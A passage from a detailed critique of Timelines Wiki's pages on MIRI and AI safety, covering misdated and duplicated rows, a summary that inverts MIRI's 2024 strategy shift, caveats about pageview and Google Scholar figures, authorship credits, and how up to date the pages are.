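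The missing background matters more in the row for January 30, 2013, when MIRI announced that it had changed its name. That row is a single sentence with the old name and the new one. According to 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012), a blog post from the day of the sale, Singularity University had also bought the rights to the name "Singularity Institute". Neither row includes the fact that MIRI had sold its name less than two months before announcing a new one.

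The renaming row is thin, but it has a footnote to MIRI's own announcement, where readers can quickly confirm the date. Longterm Wiki, another reference site, lists the same event in its table on MIRI without a source.

### Promotional prose and a wrong summary

In his December 2024 review on Timelines Wiki, Naik suggested that the editors reread the rules for details. He found many rows "a bit LLM-y", meaning they sounded like the output of a large language model. They had a "triumphalist PR tone" and told readers things were important instead of showing it.

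The row for May 2024 has this problem. MIRI's new governance team had answered requests for comment from two American agencies and the United Nations. The row ends: "This proactive engagement highlights MIRI's strategic involvement in shaping international AI governance". But it includes none of the team's recommendations. Judging by their titles, three of its four footnotes link to the agencies' documents rather than MIRI's answers.

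Naik also objected to details that editors seemed to have picked because they came first. The row for a February 2011 conversation between GiveWell and MIRI is mostly about a "Persistent Problems Group", which was to gather experts to make sense of research on subjects like nutrition. Naik found this interesting but not central, and noticed that it was the first of five points in MIRI's first answer. His third complaint was missing follow-up. For example, the September 2012 row covers MIRI starting to manage its volunteers through a platform called Youtopia, but not whether this worked.

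He thought the tone was mostly a matter of style, not substance, but at least one row is also wrong in substance. The row for January 2024, on MIRI's new strategy, describes "a shift towards more rigorous theoretical work and empirical validation", which is nearly the opposite of the change described in its two sources. In the strategy update, MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, put it more plainly, describing the new top priority as "broad public communication and policy change".

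The update, which the page already cited, contains the explanation Naik was looking for. It also supports Naik's suspicion that ChatGPT had a lot to do with MIRI's change of course. MIRI cited ChatGPT's release as an example of what had made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss extinction from AI, and said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. MIRI had also lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time.

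A footnote to the update has material for a more balanced row. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI had more to offer in the medium to long term through research than through public communication.

### Wrong dates and a repeated event

The same row wrongly dates the strategy update January 14, 2024, and its footnote dates it May 14. A list of links beneath MIRI's announcement of its new leadership dates it January 5. The nine-day difference hardly matters here, but other errors on the page change the order of events.

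One of them concerns *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a long post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The row is dated June 19, 2023, and both of its footnotes are dated August 10, 2023. A bibliography entry for Christiano (2022) gives the date as June 19, 2022, which must be the right year. Christiano wrote the post partly in response to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which the MIRI page correctly dates to June 5, 2022. He was replying to an argument among specialists two weeks after it appeared. In the table, his post comes after the release of ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, so it looks like a response to a public campaign that had not begun when he wrote it.

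The Visible Thoughts Project has three rows, which is too many. On November 29, 2021, MIRI (2021) offered to pay writers for text adventure games annotated with the thoughts behind each step of the story. It hoped to use them to train a language model to produce its own reasoning in a form people could read. It would pay $20,000 each for the first ten games and $1 million for the next hundred. The first row, for November, leaves out the payments. The second is for December, when MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) repeated the offer, and it includes the payments but not the project's name. The third, under April 25, 2022, lists the original announcement again as if it were new. It comes after two rows for May and June 2022, and its footnote has a date in April 2023.

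A reader could reasonably think that MIRI made the offer two or three times. None of these rows covers how it turned out, although a separate row lists the project's closure in May 2024. According to the announcement page, MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes in March 2023 and began to pay $10 a step, or about $10,000 for a game of the usual length.

In another case, the footnote's date is wrong and the row's is probably right. A row dated June 7, 2024 describes MIRI's Rob Bensinger responding to a discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", but the footnote gives the date as May 2023. According to Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Aschenbrenner released "Situational Awareness" on June 4, 2024. It is about how soon AI will match people at most intellectual work, but the row's text is about "nuanced challenges in AI situational awareness", so the row's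 author seems to have mistaken the title for the subject.

A citation on every row makes errors like these easy to find, but it does not prevent them. Some are visible without opening a link, because the date in the row differs from the date in the footnote. The dates can also differ when the row is correct, as in the row for the April 2023 leadership change, which cites MIRI's announcement from that October. Readers can find errors of meaning, like the one about MIRI's strategy, only by reading the source.

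According to the footnotes, every faulty row described here from 2022 onwards cites pages that an editor retrieved in September 2024, so the mistakes probably come from a single round of work. Anyone using this copy of the page should start by checking the rows with that retrieval date against their sources.

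## Attention figures, and the notes on how a page was made

A full timeline shows what an organisation did, but usually not how many people noticed. Many pages therefore have a section of numerical and visual data below the table. According to Timelines Wiki's *Visual and numerical data in timelines*, another guideline page, the standard sources are:

- Google Scholar, for how many academic works mention a term each year
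- Google Trends, for how often people have searched for it since 2004
- Google Ngram Viewer, for how often it appears in books
- Wikipedia pageviews, the number of times people loaded an article

The MIRI page has all four, but the AI safety page has no pageview figures. This may be because the editors recommend them only for subjects that have had a Wikipedia article for long enough.

The three Google sources work best for a subject with one settled name. Ngram works for malaria, for instance, but not for a very new topic. Trends is uninformative about nonprofit evaluation because people interested in the subject don't all search for that phrase. The editors warn that "AI safety" has many variants, so readers may need to check several search terms. But the Trends chart on the AI safety page uses only "AI safety", so it leaves out searches for "AI alignment".

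The MIRI page does better because it compares searches for the institute's name with searches that Google assigns to the institute as a topic. Its Ngram chart is less useful because it covers 2000 to 2019, and MIRI took its present name only in 2013, so there was almost nothing to find for most of that period.

### Wikipedia views of MIRI

The pageviews chart on Timelines Wiki's MIRI page uses data from March 2021. It covers desktop views only and includes three titles the article has had. A red line marks June 2015, after which the numbers exclude bots (programs that load web pages automatically).

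Counting only desktop views matters because people were moving to phones. Rice and Naik studied 16 groups of Wikipedia articles, with data from December 2007 to August 2016. Desktop views generally fell from around 2011 or 2013 until 2015. When they added mobile views, which they had only from July 2015, 12 of the 16 groups climbed back into the top quarter of their range. So any fall in MIRI's desktop views in those years may have had nothing to do with MIRI.

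How much mobile views add to the total depends on the subject. If a fraction *p* of an article's views are mobile, its total is 1/(1 − *p*) times its desktop views. Mobile views made up 12% of the total for articles on programming languages and 58% for articles on musicians, so the totals were about 1.1 and 2.4 times the desktop views. For philanthropic foundations, perhaps the group most like MIRI, the mobile share was 34%, so the total was about 1.5 times the desktop views.

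A growing mobile share can also make steady interest look like decline on a desktop-only chart. If an article gets 1,000 views every month while the mobile share rises from 10% to 40%, its desktop views fall from 900 to 600, a drop of a third.

Even so, the editors had a good reason to leave mobile views out. Adding them from July 2015 would have created a jump in that month, and there was no data for single articles to correct the earlier years. A second chart, with desktop and mobile views from 2015 onwards, would have avoided this problem and helped readers judge sudden spikes. Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, suggests comparing desktop with mobile views when a page has unusually high traffic, because very few mobile views can be a sign of bots.

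Wikipedia's article on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has had three titles, so a chart of the current title alone would make interest in MIRI seem to begin on February 1, 2013, when editors moved the article to that title. Until December 23, 2011, Wikipedia had separate articles called "Singularity Institute" and "Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence". Editors merged them under the longer title, then moved the merged article to the shorter one on April 16, 2012.

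A count that leaves out the old titles would also miss later readers who reach the article through a redirect, because Wikimedia counts those views under the old title. Including all three titles solves this. However, a person who read both articles before they were merged counted twice, so the merger could have lowered views in early 2012 without any loss of readers.

The June 2015 change is harder to correct for. Naik's *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)* (2015) gives an official estimate that bots made up about 15% of views. The share is probably higher for obscure articles, because search engines and other programs periodically visit every page. In Naik's example, bots visit a page three times a day, or at least 90 times a month. At that rate, an article with 400 human views a month would lose nearly a fifth of its count once bots were excluded. In the later study,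 Rice and Naik estimate that bots usually make up less than 20% of traffic and almost always less than 40%.

A moderate drop at the red line is therefore not evidence that people lost interest in MIRI. Comparing 2012 with 2014, or 2017 with 2019, is safer than comparing 2014 with 2017. The date of the break can also differ between charts. Rice and Naik's graphs use the same website as the MIRI chart, but their desktop data change source in January 2016.

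Pageviews also don't show why people read an article. Wikimedia does not publish where an article's readers live or which links brought them there, so a historian who wants to connect a spike in views with a news story can only compare the dates.

### Two tables from Google Scholar

Unlike the charts, the Scholar tables give exact figures that a reader can compare. The editors compiled the table on Timelines Wiki's AI safety page on May 13, 2021, and the one on the MIRI page on October 1, 2021. The AI safety table covers four search terms, two of which are shown below.

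| Year | "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" | artificial intelligence safety | friendly artificial intelligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012 | 6 | 26,000 | 14,800 |
| 2014 | 61 | 29,800 | 16,400 |
| 2016 | 93 | 34,600 | 18,400 |
| 2017 | 128 | 39,300 | 21,000 |
| 2018 | 134 | 47,300 | 25,300 |
| 2019 | 127 | 52,700 | 28,500 |
| 2020 | 138 | 43,700 | 29,200 |

The MIRI search puts the name in quotation marks so that Scholar looks for the exact phrase. The count rises from 6 in 2012 to 29 in 2013 and 138 in 2020. The search leaves out works that mention only the Singularity Institute, MIRI's old name, so the jump from 2012 to 2013 is at least partly due to the name change. A column for the old name would have fixed this, much as the pageviews chart includes the old titles.

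The table also has 28 mentions from 2001 to 2012, before MIRI had its present name. Some may be early papers that MIRI reissued later, and Scholar may have misdated others. Either way, the small numbers before 2013 don't measure how often scholars cited the organisation at the time.

The terms in the AI safety table have no quotation marks, and the results are much stranger. "Friendly artificial intelligence" has 463 results for 1980, about two decades before Yudkowsky began publishing on Friendly AI. Scholar probably counted works that contain the separate words, such as a paper on artificial intelligence that describes a program as user-friendly, though the page doesn't confirm this.

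The growth rates also suggest that the table measures the growth of writing about AI in general, with only a faint signal from safety research. From 2017 to 2019, results for all four terms, which also include "ethical artificial intelligence" and "global risk artificial intelligence", rose by 33% to 37%. Four distinct debates would be unlikely to grow at almost the same rate.

This matters for Naik's question about whether MIRI had lost significance in its field. MIRI's mentions were almost flat from 2017 to 2019, while results for "artificial intelligence safety" rose by about a third. If those results mostly track AI in general, the difference shows only that mentions of MIRI grew more slowly than coverage of AI, which wouldn't confirm the decline Naik suspected. A fairer test would compare mentions of MIRI and other AI safety organisations, each under its exact name.

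The drop from 52,700 to 43,700 in 2020 also doesn't show that interest in AI safety fell. Timelines Wiki warns that Scholar's data for the last three to five years are often incomplete, and the editors ran this search less than five months after the year ended. Missing data doesn't fully explain the drop, since results for "ethical artificial intelligence" rose by 15% in the same year. The figures are also rounded, so they may be estimates that vary between searches. Repeating the searches would be the best way to check. Scholar had five more months to add results before the MIRI search, but that table's figures for the last few years could also be too low.

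### Who wrote the pages, and who paid

The meta information note on Timelines Wiki's MIRI page credits Rice with the initial version and names no other author. The AI safety page credits Rice with the first version, Naik with expanding it considerably and Sanchez with adding graphs. The MIRI note leaves out Hith, whose work Naik reviewed twice in late 2024. A reader who relied on the note could easily blame Rice for rows that someone else added seven years after he began the page.

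Rice likes to work on his own computer and track his changes in Git, a program that records successive versions of a file, so the wiki's revision history shows his edits only in bulk. Both pages direct readers to the Git histories for the smaller steps. Those histories would be a historian's best evidence of the order in which Rice found his events, and of which sources shaped the page early on.

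The wiki's revisions can still show how a page's account of its subject has changed. Timelines Wiki records the size of a May 5, 2018 edit to the OpenAI page, 2,511 bytes, but no summary of its purpose. The page's big picture then had two periods, "Background" for 2014–2015 and "Establishment" from 2015 onward, and by June 2026 it had four.

The MIRI and AI safety pages each have one sentence noting that funding information is available, without an amount or the funder's name. In the pageviews study, Rice thanks Naik, the other main author, for sponsoring his work on it. The study also mentions funding content creation as a reason to care about Wikipedia's audience. If fewer people read Wikipedia, there would be less reason to pay for articles there instead of on another site.

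The MIRI page's list of missing items shows a more awkward connection. It quotes Naik as saying that his work with Luke Muehlhauser "would no longer be sponsored by MIRI", because MIRI's research had become more narrowly mathematical. So MIRI had once sponsored work by a person who now reviews its timeline. His reviews show no obvious favour. He criticised the promotional tone and asked on Timelines Wiki whether the page should cover controversies around a former MIRI employee. Still, the connection should appear beside the funding sentence, where a reader would look for it.

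### Feedback and missing items

Both pages list places to send feedback, and some of the wiki's discussion pages show what happens to it. On the discussion page for the Our World in Data timeline, a reviewer pointed out that the website's launch was dated May 2014 in the yearly summary but June 2014 in the full timeline. That comment now has a tick beside it. A question about where some early articles had appeared has a cross, and Sanchez explains that he could not find out.

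The reviewer also read Wikipedia's article on Our World in Data and thought the timeline covered what was in it. This is a sensible check for omissions but a weaker one for errors, because two pages that rely on the same sources can share the same mistakes.

The lists of missing items are untidy but useful to a historian. One note on the MIRI page reads "who is Tyler Emerson?", although Emerson has his own period in the page's big picture section. Other notes are reminders to mention the inventor Ray Kurzweil and to work out how to cover publications. Some notes are out of date, such as a suggestion to add the largest donations.

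Several notes on Timelines Wiki's AI safety page confirm that events without dates tend to be left out. The editors know of more results from Yudkowsky's AI box experiments, in which a person playing an AI tries to talk another into releasing it, but have no dates for them. They would also like to cover the change of vocabulary from "friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "AI alignment", but it was too gradual to list as an event. Knowing about that change would help readers interpret the Scholar table, where the same idea could appear under a different name each decade.

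In another note, the writer thinks some work by Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, should be on the page but doesn't know enough to choose which, and adds that the same probably goes for other technical researchers. The page may therefore cover organisations, grants and public arguments better than the research itself, because its editors found those easier to judge.

The MIRI page's update strategy is to check certain parts of MIRI's blog and big news coverage. This is quick, but it makes the timeline depend on how much MIRI chooses to publish. MIRI paused its newsletter and public communications in July 2022, and the September 2024 copy of the page has no rows between then and February 2023. In his September review on Timelines Wiki, Naik suggested copying over a December 2022 row from the AI safety page about how MIRI's researchers were responding to other organisations' safety plans.

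### How current a copy is

A page can become unreliable well before the date of its last row. The coverage notice on Timelines Wiki's MIRI page says the page probably misses important developments after November 2021. Seventeen rows in the September 2024 copy come after that date, including the misdated post by Paul Christiano and the mistaken summary of MIRI's new strategy, so the notice is worth taking seriously.

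The attention figures stop even earlier. The MIRI page's charts date from March 2021 and its Scholar table from October 2021. The Trends chart on the AI safety page ends in January 2021. None of them covers the release of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the surge of public interest in AI extended to MIRI.

The May 2026 copy of Timelines Wiki's AI safety page has no coverage notice, although it needs one because its last row was already a year old. The row for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still describes the book as scheduled for release on September 16, 2025, so someone evidently wrote it before the book came out, and nobody had updated it eight months after the release.

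These differences are another reason not to compare pages by their length. Timelines Wiki warns that two timelines can be at different stages of completion, and treats a subject with no page as the extreme case, a "null string" timeline. If an organisation's timeline shows little activity in 2025, the reason may only be that its editor stopped updating the page.

### Who cites the timelines

At least two reference works cite the MIRI timeline. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists it as a source in its entry on MIRI. Pablo Stafforini, who writes about effective altruism, includes the timeline in his online bibliography and lists Rice as its author.

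These citations show that people close to the subject find the timeline useful, but they are weak evidence that it is accurate. Both come from the movement where MIRI found many of its supporters. They also may not be independent, because the history of the EA Forum entry includes an editor called Pablo, who may well be Stafforini.

Both citations also date the timeline to June 30, 2017, when it had no rows for the seven years that followed. An editor of the EA Forum entry seems to have noticed this, and changed the credit from Rice alone to "Rice, Issa et al." and noted an update beside the original date. A reader checking a claim needs that later date, because a row in the current page may not have existed when somebody cited the page.
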